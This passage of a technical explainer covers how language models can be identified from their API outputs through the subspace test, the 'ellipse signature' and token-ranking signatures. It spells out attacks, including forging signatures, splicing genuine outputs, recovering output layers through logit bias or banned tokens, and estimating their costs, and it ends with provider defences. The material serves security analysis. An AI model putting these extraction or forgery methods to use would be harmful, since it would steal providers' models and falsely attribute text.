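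Temperature, system prompts and the amount of reasoning do not affect the subspace test, because they leave the subspace unchanged. Repetition penalties can still cause a false alarm if the API applies them before it returns logprobs, because they change the logits of only some tokens.

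## The ellipse signature and the cost of forging it

The subspace test is easy to fool, because anyone who knows the subspace can move another model's outputs into it. A second constraint makes forgery much harder. Almost all current language models normalise the hidden vector just before the output layer, which confines their outputs to one curved surface inside the subspace. Carlini and colleagues described the surface in an appendix as a way to learn more about W. Finlayson and colleagues later proposed using it to identify models and named it the ellipse signature.

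### From a sphere to an ellipse

Normalisation rescales a vector to a fixed length and keeps its direction. Call the result x, and choose units so that its length is 1. The layer then usually multiplies each entry of x by a learned number and sometimes adds another, which gives the hidden state:

$$h = \gamma \odot x + \beta, \qquad \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The vectors γ and β, like W, are the same for every prompt.

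The vectors of length 1 form a sphere. Multiplying them by γ and W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse (strictly, a hyperellipsoid), and adding β moves its centre. Log-ratios are linear in the logits, so they lie on an ellipse too.

The toy model from the first section had no normalisation, so its hidden state could be any pair of numbers. Suppose we add a layer that rescales every hidden state (a, b) to length √5. The state (1, 2) is possible, because 1 + 4 = 5, but (3, 4) isn't. The log-ratios (a, b, a + b) still lie on the plane where the third is the sum of the first two, but they now form an ellipse within it. The ellipse extends 3.87 from its centre where a = b and 2.24 where a = −b. A forger who knows only the plane might produce (3, 4, 7), which passes the subspace test but isn't on the ellipse.

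Khilar describes the same structure as a set of linear equations and a single quadratic one. A model with V = 100,000 and d = 4,096 already obeys 95,903 linear equations, but the quadratic one is still useful because it is much harder for outsiders to learn than the linear ones.

### Checking an output

To check an output, a verifier uses W to compute h from the log-ratios, undoes β and γ, and measures how far the length of the result is from 1:

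$$\text{distance} = \Big|\, \big\lVert (h - \beta) / \gamma \big\rVert - 1 \,\Big|$$

In the toy model, (1, 2, 3) gives h = (1, 2), which has length √5. Dividing by √5 gives 1, so the distance is 0. For (3, 4, 7), h = (3, 4) has length 5, which becomes 5/√5 = 2.24 after the same division, so the distance is 1.24. The verifier doesn't need the prompt or the rest of the model. A single output is enough if it includes logprobs for at least d + 1 tokens.

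Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They first replaced each output with the closest one in every other model's subspace, measured on the tokens that all the models share, so that only the ellipse could distinguish the models. The outputs' average distance to the ellipse was always smallest for the model that had produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The check also separated the final Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

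The test is strong evidence that different models have different ellipses. But the researchers had the exact parameters and ran the models themselves, so the test doesn't show how much tolerance a verifier would need for the varying outputs of a commercial server.

The check is also weaker if the API returns logprobs for d tokens or fewer, because the verifier can then only rule models out. In the toy model, the log-ratio of token 1 is always between −2.24 and 2.24, so a value of 3 must come from another model, but a value of 1 could come from the toy model or another one.

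A temperature other than 1 enlarges or shrinks the whole ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues note that all outputs then miss the original ellipse by the same distance, so a verifier can still recognise them. The distance is exactly the same only if β is zero, and the verifier needs several outputs. The verifier can't infer an unknown temperature from a single output, because almost any point in the subspace is on the ellipse at *some* temperature. For example, the toy model would produce (3, 4, 7) from the permitted state (1.34, 1.79) at a temperature of 0.45.

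### How many outputs a forger needs

The obvious way to forge the signature is to learn the ellipse from genuine outputs. Describe each output by d log-ratios, r₁ to r_d. The points on an ellipse satisfy an equation of the form

$$\sum_{i \le j} Q_{ij}\, r_i r_j + \sum_i P_i\, r_i = 1$$

with d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. Each output provides one linear equation in those coefficients, so the attacker needs d(d + 3)/2 outputs, or about d²/2.

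In the toy model, an attacker needs five outputs to determine the ellipse. Suppose the attacker has only four, with (a, b) equal to (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). These fit the true equation, a² + b² = 5, but they also fit a different ellipse, a²/2 + b²/8 = 1. A fifth output, (2, 1), fits only the true one. The same argument holds for any d. If the attacker has too few outputs in general position, then for every new point, some ellipse passes through all the known outputs and misses that point. So in the worst case an attacker needs on the order of d² outputs to be sure of forging even one.

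The table gives the estimates by Finlayson and colleagues. The costs use OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025, and the fitting times are extrapolations for 64 CPUs.

| Model | d | Outputs needed | Cost of the queries | Time to fit the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 | 4 years |
| Llama, 8B | 4,096 | 8,394,752 | – | 254 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 | – |
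| 70B-scale model | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 | 16,167 years |

An attacker can recover a full output from about d logprobs, but the cost of forging the signature still grows slightly faster than d³. The number of outputs needed grows with d², each takes about d logprobs, and the prompts have to get longer once the attacker runs out of single-token prompts.

The $16.5 million figure is hypothetical because it combines the width of Llama 3 70B with the price of gpt-4-turbo. It is 109 times the figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. The greater width accounts for a factor of about 5.5, and the higher price per token accounts for the other factor of 20. At gpt-3.5-turbo's price, the larger ellipse would cost about $820,000. If gpt-3.5-turbo has d = 4,096 instead of 4,650, its ellipse would cost about $103,000. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* schedules gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-turbo for shutdown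 on 23 October 2026, so these figures are mainly a guide to scale.

A rival company could afford any of these sums, but the number of calls may be a bigger obstacle. At four logprobs per call, recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's ellipse takes 12.6 billion calls, or 24 years at 1,000 calls a minute. Reading ten generated positions per call, as Carlini and colleagues did, might cut that to 2.4 years if the outputs at successive positions differ enough to be useful.

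### Fitting the ellipse

The attacker then has to solve for the coefficients. Standard methods take time proportional to n³ for n equations in n unknowns. Here n is about d²/2, so the time grows with d⁶, and doubling d multiplies it by 64. *Robust Ellipsoid Fitting Using Axial Distance and Combination* (2023) gives the same growth rate for ordinary least-squares fitting.

Finlayson and colleagues timed their program for d between 8 and 256 and extrapolated to the sizes of real models. They warn that the results are only meant to give intuition. Their estimate of 4 years for babbage-002 looks wrong. The times for the two Llama models follow d⁶ almost exactly, and on the same curve 4 years corresponds to d = 2,048, the size of the older babbage. The curve gives about eight months for babbage-002.

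Memory is also a problem. For d = 4,650, a table of all the equations has about 10¹⁴ entries and takes up some 935 terabytes in 64-bit numbers. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPUs did not have enough memory for large enough models, and that approximate methods ruined the accuracy of the result.

A computation that would take thousands of years on 64 CPUs could in principle take about 15 minutes on one of the fastest supercomputers. Solving 10.8 million equations directly takes about 8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and these machines perform more than 10¹⁸ per second on this type of problem. This estimate ignores rounding errors and assumes an ordinary fit, which doesn't guarantee that the result is an ellipse. But it suggests that the signature of a model this size is out of reach for most attackers, though not necessarily for a government.

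Faster algorithms also exist for the ordinary fit. Finlayson and colleagues mention some based on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, which would take time that grows as about d^5.6 instead of d⁶. They know of no method that accepts only ellipses and runs faster than d⁶, but few people have needed to fit ellipses in thousands of dimensions. *Ellipsoids from Tangents* (2026) presents a method for the somewhat different problem of finding ellipsoids in noisy data. It tests the method in up to 20 dimensions and mentions no known competitor at that size.

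### Extracting the ellipse of a small model

Finlayson and colleagues did extract the ellipse of a language model with 1 million parameters and d = 64. The main difficulty was a small constant, ε, that normalisation layers include to avoid dividing by zero. RMSNorm divides a vector by

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon + \text{mean of the squared entries}}$$

so the result is always slightly too short. With ε = 0.00001, a vector whose squared entries average 1 ends up with a length of 0.999995 instead of 1. If they average 0.001, the length is 0.995. Real outputs therefore lie just inside the ellipse, at depths that vary from prompt to prompt.

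These small errors can break the ordinary fit because the equation for an ellipse also describes other surfaces. The hyperbola b²/2 − a² = 1 passes through the same four toy outputs as the two ellipses above. When Finlayson and colleagues applied the fitting method of Carlini and colleagues to small models, it sometimes returned a surface that wasn't an ellipse, so Finlayson and colleagues switched to a method that accepts only ellipses.

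On a randomly initialised model without ε, this method recovered the parameters with errors below 10⁻¹⁵. On the trained model, it recovered the rotation, stretches and centre closely, though it slightly underestimated the stretches, as expected if the outputs lie inside the ellipse. More outputs improved the fit until the error from ε dominated. The experiment used up to about 40,000 outputs, nearly 20 times the minimum.

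ε should affect larger models less. The lengths of the normalised vectors clustered more tightly around 1 for Llama 3 (d = 4,096) than for another trained model with d = 64. So ε is probably not what protects large models. The paper also doesn't report whether new outputs made from the recovered ellipse would pass the check, a stricter test than comparing parameters.

### What the ellipse adds to a stolen output layer

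The ellipse also reveals more of W than the extraction attack, which recovers W only up to the unknown matrix G. In the toy example, the attack recovered the rows (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0).

In the attacker's coordinates (s, t), the hidden states lie on the ellipse s² + 2st + 2t² = 5. The attacker looks for a change of coordinates that turns this ellipse into a circle, and a = s + t, b = t works because (s + t)² + t² = s² + 2st + 2t². Making the matching correction to the stolen rows recovers the true rows, (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

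In general the attacker can't be sure of finding the true rows, because a circle looks the same after any rotation or reflection. The recovered rows have the correct lengths and angles to each other, but their orientation is unknown. (If γ isn't the same for every entry, these are the lengths and angles of W's rows after γ has rescaled its columns.) Recovering the lengths and angles reduces the number of unknowns in G from d² to about d²/2, or from 16.8 million to 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone can't reduce this number further, even when ε isn't zero, because ε affects only a vector's length, which a rotation doesn't change. The method worked when they tried it on Pythia-14M, a very small open model.

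### The ellipse as a secret key

Finlayson and colleagues propose a verification scheme modelled on cryptographic message authentication codes. In an ordinary scheme, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key and sends it with the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. In the proposed scheme, the ellipse is the key, the logprobs are the message, and their position on the ellipse serves as the tag.

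Their example is a law that requires providers to share their ellipses with a trusted third party. A user sues over a harmful output, and the provider denies that its model produced it. The third party checks whether the output's logprobs lie on the provider's ellipse.

The third party must be trustworthy, because anyone who knows the ellipse can also produce outputs on it. The user must also have kept the logprobs of at least d + 1 tokens at every position, which is about 8 megabytes for d = 4,096 and an answer of 500 tokens. A failed check doesn't rule out the provider as the source, since adding a little noise to the logprobs moves them off the ellipse.

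Finlayson and colleagues accept that a proper authentication code would be more secure. They claim the ellipse has the advantage that providers don't have to change anything, because every output already carries the signature. But nobody can check a closed model's signature until the provider discloses the ellipse, and a law that could force disclosure could also require ordinary cryptographic signatures. The ellipse seems most useful for disputes about outputs from before any such law, because they carry the signature even though no provider meant to sign them.

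### Ways around the check

The check applies to one output at a time, so an attacker can fake an answer by splicing genuine outputs together. They collect many real outputs and, for each token of the fake, pick one in which that token is the most likely. Every output in the sequence is on the ellipse, though the model never wrote the text.

Finlayson and colleagues suggest two defences. The verifier could keep a database of everything the provider's model has ever produced, though this might be too expensive. It could also run a prompt inverter on the outputs from the second half of the answer. If the inverter assigns a low probability to the start of the answer, someone has probably tampered with the sequence.

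The second defence should catch crude splices, because spotting a mismatch is easier than reconstructing a prompt word for word. It would be much weaker if the API lets an attacker write the start of the model's answer. The attacker could then submit the fake text and collect the real logprobs at each position, so every output would match the text before it. The verifier could still notice that the model gave some of the words very low probabilities. An attacker could also ask the model to repeat the harmful text and later claim to have asked something innocent, because the ellipse identifies the model but not the request.

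The signature is also vulnerable to guessing, which the paper doesn't discuss. A forger who knows the subspace can take any output in it and multiply all the log-ratios by a common factor. This keeps the order of the tokens, and one particular factor usually puts the output on the ellipse. For (3, 4, 7) that factor is 0.447. If the verifier accepts distances up to 0.0001 and the right factor is between 0.5 and 2, about 7,000 guesses cover that range. A tolerance of 0.000001 raises the number to only about 700,000. Guessing a typical 128-bit cryptographic tag would take around 10³⁸ attempts.

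A verifier can prevent this by limiting the number of checks and never revealing the distance. It should also give one verdict on the whole answer instead of one per token, because the forger then has to get every factor right at once. With 7,000 possibilities per token, ten tokens have about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations.

Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of fitting the ellipse grows only as a power of d, the model's width, which is far from a cryptographic guarantee. Cryptographers want a cost that grows exponentially with the length of the key, so that a slightly longer key makes up for faster computers. A provider also can't double d just to strengthen its signature.

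They also can't rule out a way to produce new points on the ellipse without fitting it, so they call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable. The argument about four toy outputs sets a minimum on how many genuine outputs a forger needs, but not on how long it takes to find a new point once they have enough. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) describes the ellipse result as evidence that forging a model's *parameters* is expensive. It leaves open whether forging individual outputs is any easier, both for the ellipse and for its own signature based on the order of tokens.

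## Token rankings as a signature and as a leak

The methods so far use logprobs, or logits that an outsider reconstructs from many text answers. A provider could instead return only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. In June 2026 Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that this order alone identifies a model. They also proved that copying this signature is, in the worst case, much harder than copying the ellipse. But long rankings reveal d and a rough version of the output layer.

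In April 2026, it was still an open question whether an unforgeable signature exists. Finlayson (2026) raised it in a lecture that month, *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, because anyone who can see logits can forge the known signatures.

### Why most orders can't occur

In the toy model from the first section, the logits of tokens 3 and 4 always have the same sum as those of tokens 1 and 2. So the model can never produce the order 3, 4, 1, 2, in which token 3 ranks above token 1 and token 4 ranks above token 2.

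The same kind of limit applies to any model with d well below V. Tokens i and j tie when (w_i − w_j) · h = 0, and the hidden states h that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin. Each pair of tokens has its own plane, and these planes cut the space of hidden states into cones. The token ranking changes only when h crosses a plane, so each cone corresponds to one ranking.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues illustrate this with a random matrix with V = 7 and d = 3. Its 21 pairs of tokens give 21 planes, which make 352 cones, so the matrix allows 352 of the 5,040 orders of seven tokens. A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1967 gives the number for any matrix whose rows are in general position:

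$$Q(V, d) = Q(V-1, d) + (V-1)\,Q(V-1, d-1)$$

Six tokens in three dimensions have 172 possible orders, each occupying its own cone. A seventh token has a plane of ties with each of the other six, and each plane splits 30 of the 172 cones in two. Seven tokens therefore have 172 + 6 × 30 = 352 possible orders.

| V | d | Orders the model allows | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 352 | 5,040 |
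| 32,000 | 400 | about 10^2,608 | about 10^130,270 |

Two models with the same V and d normally allow the same number of token orders, but not the same set of orders. This set is the model's ranking signature. Temperature doesn't affect the signature because it doesn't change the order of the logits.

### Checking a ranking

A verifier who knows W can test a ranking by looking for a hidden state that produces it. If t₁ is the top token, t₂ the next and so on, h has to satisfy

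$$(w_{t_1} - w_{t_2}) \cdot h > 0, \quad (w_{t_2} - w_{t_3}) \cdot h > 0, \quad \ldots$$

The verifier only needs to compare neighbouring tokens in the ranking, because if t₁ ranks above t₂ and t₂ ranks above t₃, then t₁ ranks above t₃. This gives V − 1 linear inequalities in d unknowns. Multiplying h by a positive number doesn't change the order, so the verifier can replace "> 0" with "≥ 1" and solve the problem with a linear program. Grivas and colleagues used the same method to test whether a particular token can ever rank first.

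A short proof shows that this model can't produce the order 3, 4, 1, 2. The verifier adds the first gap (ℓ₃ − ℓ₄), twice the second (ℓ₄ − ℓ₁) and the third (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂). The sum is ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ − ℓ₁ − ℓ₂, which is always 0 in this model, but that order would make all three gaps positive, so their sum couldn't be 0.

If the API returns only the top k tokens in order, the last of them must also score higher than every token that isn't on the list. This again gives V − 1 inequalities. As with the other signatures, the verifier doesn't need the prompt.

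### How long a ranking has to be

Short ranked lists of top tokens reveal almost nothing about which model produced them. If some hidden state makes k tokens tie for first place, a small change to that state can usually put them in any order, as long as k is no larger than the hidden size d. *Lost in Backpropagation* and Basri and Jacobs likewise found that low rank hardly restricts a model's top tokens.

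Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested random matrices with V = 10,000 and d = 100. The share of random token lists that the matrices could produce fell suddenly as the lists got longer, from most lists of 9 tokens to few lists of 16.

Telling two real models apart takes a longer list than ruling out a random list for a random matrix, because real models resemble one another more. Pythia-70M has two versions, one trained on a full text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. In a test of 100 rankings from the deduplicated version, the top 370 tokens were enough to show that half of the rankings could not have come from the other version.

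With full rankings, the test can detect far smaller differences. A single training step that changed no weight by more than 0.000122 made all 100 full rankings impossible. That is about the smallest amount by which a 16-bit number near 0.2 can change.

The test also told apart Olmo 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and its Instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. It did so at k = 2,481, well below the model's hidden size of 4,096.

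### What noise does to the test

The test is sensitive enough to detect one training step, so rounding can also make a ranking look as if it came from a different model. Counting the cones and the walls between them shows that, on average, only about 2(d − 1) of the neighbouring pairs in a ranking can swap places without making the ranking impossible for that model. For Pythia-70M, with d = 512 and V = 50,304, that is about 1,000 of 50,303 pairs. One accidental swap in a full ranking is therefore usually enough to cause this error.

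Small changes in the hidden state are harmless, as they are for the subspace, if the whole list comes from a single run. Rounding after the multiplication by W is more harmful. If the logits are spread over a range of 25, neighbours are about 0.0005 apart on average, but 16-bit numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so many tokens would tie and the server would have to order them arbitrarily. A provider who wanted outsiders to use full rankings as a signature would need to compute the last step more precisely. Short lists are less affected by rounding because the gaps between the top tokens are larger.

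### Why copying the signature is hard

The forger has to solve the same inequalities as the verifier, but without knowing W. The inequalities then contain products of unknown entries of W and h, so they are quadratic and a linear program can't solve them.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues prove that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

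Their proof rests on a result about points in a plane, the case d = 2. Each token is a point, h is a direction, and the tokens are ranked by how far along that direction their points lie. As h turns through half a circle, neighbouring tokens in the ranking trade places one pair at a time until the order has completely reversed, and every pair trades places exactly once.

Not every sequence of orders that follows these rules can come from a set of points. The mathematician Perrin conjectured in 1882 that every such sequence can, according to *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications* (Hoffmann and Merckx, 2018). Goodman and Pollack later disproved this with the "bad pentagon", a sequence of orders of five points that obeys every rule but that no five points can produce.

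Hoffmann and Merckx prove that telling the possible sequences from the impossible ones is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. That problem defines a class called the existential theory of the reals, or ∃ℝ, which contains every problem in NP and probably harder ones, though nobody has proved that. A fast forging method would also be a fast way to tell whether a sequence is possible, because anyone could run it on the sequence and check whether the matrix it returned produced those orders.

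Problems in ∃ℝ are difficult partly because their solutions can be too long to write down. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) gives a simple example in which the first unknown is 2 and each new unknown is the square of the one before. After 30 squarings, the number has more than a billion binary digits, although the system of equations fits on a page.

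### The worst case and the typical case

A proof of this kind shows that no fast method works on *every* set of rankings, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a fast solution. It doesn't show that the rankings of a real language model are among the hard ones. For example, a real W consists of 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so a forger never has to find a solution with a billion digits.

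Research on a closely related problem suggests that the gap between the worst case and the typical case can be very large. An order type records whether every three points in a plane turn clockwise or anticlockwise, and the question is again whether any points fit a given record. In the worst case, the number of digits each coordinate needs grows exponentially with the number of points. For n random points, a grid of width slightly more than n³ is almost always enough, or about 30 bits per coordinate for 1,000 points. In *Smoothed Analysis of Order Types*, van der Hoog, Miltzow and van Schaik (2019) prove that even the worst arrangement almost always fits on a grid of manageable size after its points are shifted slightly at random.

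They show that the problem typically drops from ∃ℝ to NP, which is weaker than their conclusion that it is "much easier for realistic instances than in the worst case". Someone could check guessed points quickly, but finding them could still take very long. Trained weights also aren't random points, so the result doesn't settle how hard it is to forge a language model.

Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every key, and NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. Their keys had a special structure, which Adi Shamir exploited to break the system in polynomial time. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown their signature to be cryptographically secure, and that they know of no results on the average-case hardness of ∃ℝ problems.

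This guarantee is still stronger than the ellipse's, because no known method copies a ranking signature as fast as existing methods fit an ellipse.

### Forging one output

The theorem is about copying the whole set of allowed rankings. A forger who wants to blame a model for something it didn't write needs only one allowed ranking for each token of the fake text, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

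In a model without a fixed bias vector on its logits, if h produces a ranking, −h produces the same ranking in reverse. So anyone with one genuine full ranking can reverse it to get another that passes the linear program. The reversed ranking would be useless for faking text, since it puts the least likely tokens on top, but it shows that a model being hard to copy doesn't make its individual outputs hard to forge. A forger could also splice genuine rankings together, as with the ellipse.

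Other researchers use "unforgeable" to describe protection against fake outputs. For example, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) calls a watermark (a pattern that a provider deliberately adds to its text) unforgeable if nobody can craft a text that the detector wrongly attributes to the model. The ranking signature doesn't offer that guarantee.

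Anyone who has W can easily do both kinds of forgery. They can choose any h and sort the entries of Wh to get a valid ranking, or put W on top of a different network to get a model with exactly the same signature. As with the ellipse, anyone who can check the signature can therefore also forge it.

### Recovering the output layer from rankings

Approximating W is much easier for an attacker. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues collect many full rankings, use each token's position in the list in place of its logit, and subtract the average position. They then apply the singular value decomposition that Carlini and colleagues applied to logits. The singular values drop sharply after the d-th, which reveals the hidden size, and the first d directions approximate the output subspace.

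This is surprising at first, because positions aren't linear functions of h. It works because correlations between positions are almost proportional to correlations between logits. If two logits follow a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation ρ, a classical result gives the correlation between their ranks:

$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right) \approx 0.955\,\rho$$

At ρ = 0.5, the exact rank correlation is 0.483 and the approximation 0.955ρ gives 0.477. The table of logit correlations for all pairs of tokens has rank d, so the table of rank correlations is close to a table of rank d. The approximation is least accurate for each token's correlation with itself, which is 1 instead of 0.955. This difference adds 0.045 to the table's strength in every direction. For Pythia-70M, the d directions of the rank-d table have an average strength of about 94, so the drop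 after them should be easy to see.

The derivation assumes that the hidden states are Gaussian and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across contexts. The second assumption is necessary because correlations don't depend on scale. In the toy model, if the two entries of h vary independently and equally, token 3's logit varies √2 times as much as those of tokens 1 and 2. An attacker using only correlations would treat all three as varying equally and conclude that the third logit is 0.71 times the sum of the first two, instead of the sum.

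Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues tested both assumptions on real hidden states. They projected 10,000 of them onto their two main directions and found that the result was clearly not Gaussian, so they call the Gaussian assumption a rough approximation. The variance assumption held much better. Across 66,000 hidden states, most tokens' logits varied by nearly the same amount, though a small group varied less.

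Tests of the attack on Pythia-70M used up to 65,536 rankings, with both artificial Gaussian hidden states (the best case for the method) and hidden states from real documents. The recovered layer was fairly close to the true one even with real documents, and it got closer with more rankings.

### Why the approximation doesn't forge the signature

The recovered layer allows almost none of the full rankings that the true one allows. The two layers became hard to tell apart only when the researchers shortened the rankings to around k = 360 to 390. By this measure, the recovered layer is about as far from the original as the other version of Pythia-70M is.

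Collecting more rankings wouldn't help much. Even if hidden states were perfectly Gaussian, the error would fall so slowly that getting it close to zero would take an exponential number of rankings, if it got there at all. Real hidden states aren't Gaussian, so some error would remain.

Even the attacks on full logprobs might not recover W precisely enough to match its rankings. Carlini and colleagues recovered ada's layer with an average error of about 0.0005, four times the largest weight change in the training step that made all 100 rankings impossible. The comparison is loose because the models are different, but it suggests that an attacker could fail to match the rankings even after learning most of what is useful in W.

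### How many tokens to show

An API can show enough of the token ranking to identify the model without showing enough to leak the layer. If the API returns only the top k tokens, the attacker gives all the missing tokens the same position and runs the same decomposition. On Pythia-70M, the stolen layer matched the true layer better than the other version's layer did only once k reached about 16,000. The two versions can be told apart once k reaches 370, so the workable range for k is roughly 370 to 16,000.

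Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues propose k = d as a simple choice of ranking length, which means 512 tokens for Pythia-70M and 4,096 for Olmo 3 8B. Only extremely similar models would still be indistinguishable at that length. This choice reveals d, but the researchers consider that acceptable if the weights stay protected.

The standard for protection is fairly lenient, though, because it counts a leak as harmless if the stolen layer is no closer to the original than the same layer of a model with the same architecture and nearly the same training data. Nobody outside the provider has a model that similar to a closed one, so an outsider could still learn something new from a stolen layer of that quality. The upper limit of 16,000 also comes from one very small model, although Olmo 3 8B showed a similar pattern.

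### Reading the order by banning tokens

A provider can reveal rankings without meaning to. If an API always outputs the most likely token and lets users ban tokens, a user can send a prompt, note the token it returns, ban that token and send the same prompt again. The API then returns the second most likely token. Repeating this reveals one token per call, so ranking the top 512 tokens takes 512 calls.

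OpenAI's early-2024 limit of 300 biased tokens would have stopped this method after 301 places. But its API also let users raise a token's logit by a chosen amount, which was enough to recover the logits. The ranking matters more for an API that replaces logit bias with a block-list, because users can still find out which of two tokens ranks higher but can't measure the gap between their logits.

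Stealing the layer this way would be slow. One full ranking of Pythia-70M's vocabulary takes 50,303 calls, so 65,536 rankings would take about 3.3 billion calls, or about six years at 1,000 calls a minute. Variation between calls can also swap neighbouring tokens in a ranking. A few swaps among thousands of positions hardly affect the recovered layer, but they can make the ranking fail the signature check.

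## How providers responded, and whether the leak should be closed

In 2023, before the attacks on its models' output layers became public, OpenAI stopped letting API users combine the echo and logprobs options, although each still worked alone. Echo returned the user's prompt together with the model's continuation, so adding logprobs gave the user logprobs at every position in the prompt from a single call. Carlini and colleagues cite this change as a precedent for one of the defences they propose, a ban on combining logit bias with logprobs.

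### What OpenAI and Google changed

Before publishing in March 2024, Carlini and colleagues described their attack to every service they knew to be vulnerable, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. They also told several services that weren't vulnerable, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before the paper appeared. The researchers don't specify the changes, but they report that these resemble the defences they suggest and make the attack harder or more expensive.

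Finlayson and colleagues collected outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo until 19 February 2024 with a method that reads biased logprobs, so OpenAI made the change to that model after that date. They also write that OpenAI appeared to be relying on how inefficient it is to search without logprobs, by adjusting the bias until the model's choice of token changes. OpenAI therefore probably kept logit bias but stopped it from affecting the logprobs that users see.

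Carlini and colleagues published sizes only for models that OpenAI had retired. The same reasoning may now apply to gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the two models whose sizes they withheld. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives the model's shutdown date as 28 September 2026.

### What users can get in late 2026

OpenAI's newest models offer much less access to logprobs. According to *Using GPT-6*, the company's guide to its current models, developers must remove any request for logprobs unless they switch off reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so these two models never return logprobs.

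| Model | Reasoning | Logprobs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Always on | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | On | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Off | Up to 20 tokens per position |

The guide doesn't mention logit bias. OpenAI's general API reference still lists a bias of −100 to 100 next to the logprobs option, but support for each varies by model. Even where a model accepts both, the logprobs may not reflect the bias, and the cheap extraction methods work only if they do.

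Hosts of open-weight models can give users more access. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly a quarter of the endpoints they tried on OpenRouter returned logprobs. The machine-learning company Weights & Biases lists logit bias, logprobs and top-k as options for the same request. Fireworks, another host, also returns logprobs, and the documentation for LangChain, a library for connecting programs to language models, describes a setting for how many it returns at each step.

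These rules make some of the research's assumptions out of date. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, the 2025 paper that introduced PILS, describes OpenAI's API as offering logit bias, greedy decoding and the logprob of the most likely token. Finlayson and colleagues' paper on the ellipse signature likewise assumes that OpenAI's users can find the logprob of any token. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol accept neither a request for logprobs nor a temperature setting, so users can't make them always choose the most likely token, which the search that works without logprobs requires.

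Reasoning is a further obstacle. The hidden state at the start of the answer depends on the preceding reasoning, which can differ from call to call, so an attacker who combined thousands of calls would be mixing values from different hidden states. The papers' assumptions may still hold for models with reasoning turned off, if logit bias works there.

OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction in the guide. It tells developers to remove temperature and top-p (a setting that excludes unlikely tokens) in the same instruction, so the restriction looks more like a general rule for reasoning models than a defence of the output layer. Outside researchers have guessed at other reasons why providers limit logprobs. Finlayson and colleagues mention the cost of sending full outputs and the risk of distillation, which means training another model to imitate the probabilities. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues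 presume in their 2026 paper on rankings that providers want to prevent parameter stealing and prompt inversion.

### Removing logit bias

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias altogether. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full outputs without it.

An attacker learns about the output subspace only by measuring more than d log-ratios for the same prompt. An API that returns the top 20 logprobs gives 19 log-ratios per prompt, and a hidden state with d = 4,096 entries can match almost any 19 values, whatever W is. More prompts don't help, because each adds 4,096 unknowns and only 19 equations.

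Other options can let the attacker do that. An option to request the logprobs of named tokens, which Google once offered, would cover the whole vocabulary if a user repeated the call with different tokens. Carlini and colleagues warn that an unrestricted temperature setting could also leak logits. At a temperature of 10, a logit gap of 20 shrinks to 2, so very unlikely tokens start to appear in samples and an attacker can count them. But measuring logits to within about 0.1 this way takes some 10,000 appearances of each token, or a billion samples per output for a vocabulary of 100,000.

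Removing logit bias also hurts ordinary users. Developers use it to keep outputs in a required format, to imitate fine-tuning by steering the model, and to block words. In a help article, OpenAI shows how to stop a model from continuing "Once upon a" with "time". The user has to ban two tokens, one for the word with a leading space and one for the word without.

Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested replacing logit bias with a block-list, which would let users ban tokens but not raise their logits. They expected this to prevent their attack. But users can still recover the full ranking of tokens by banning each top token in turn, and Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues showed that full rankings reveal d and an approximate output layer.

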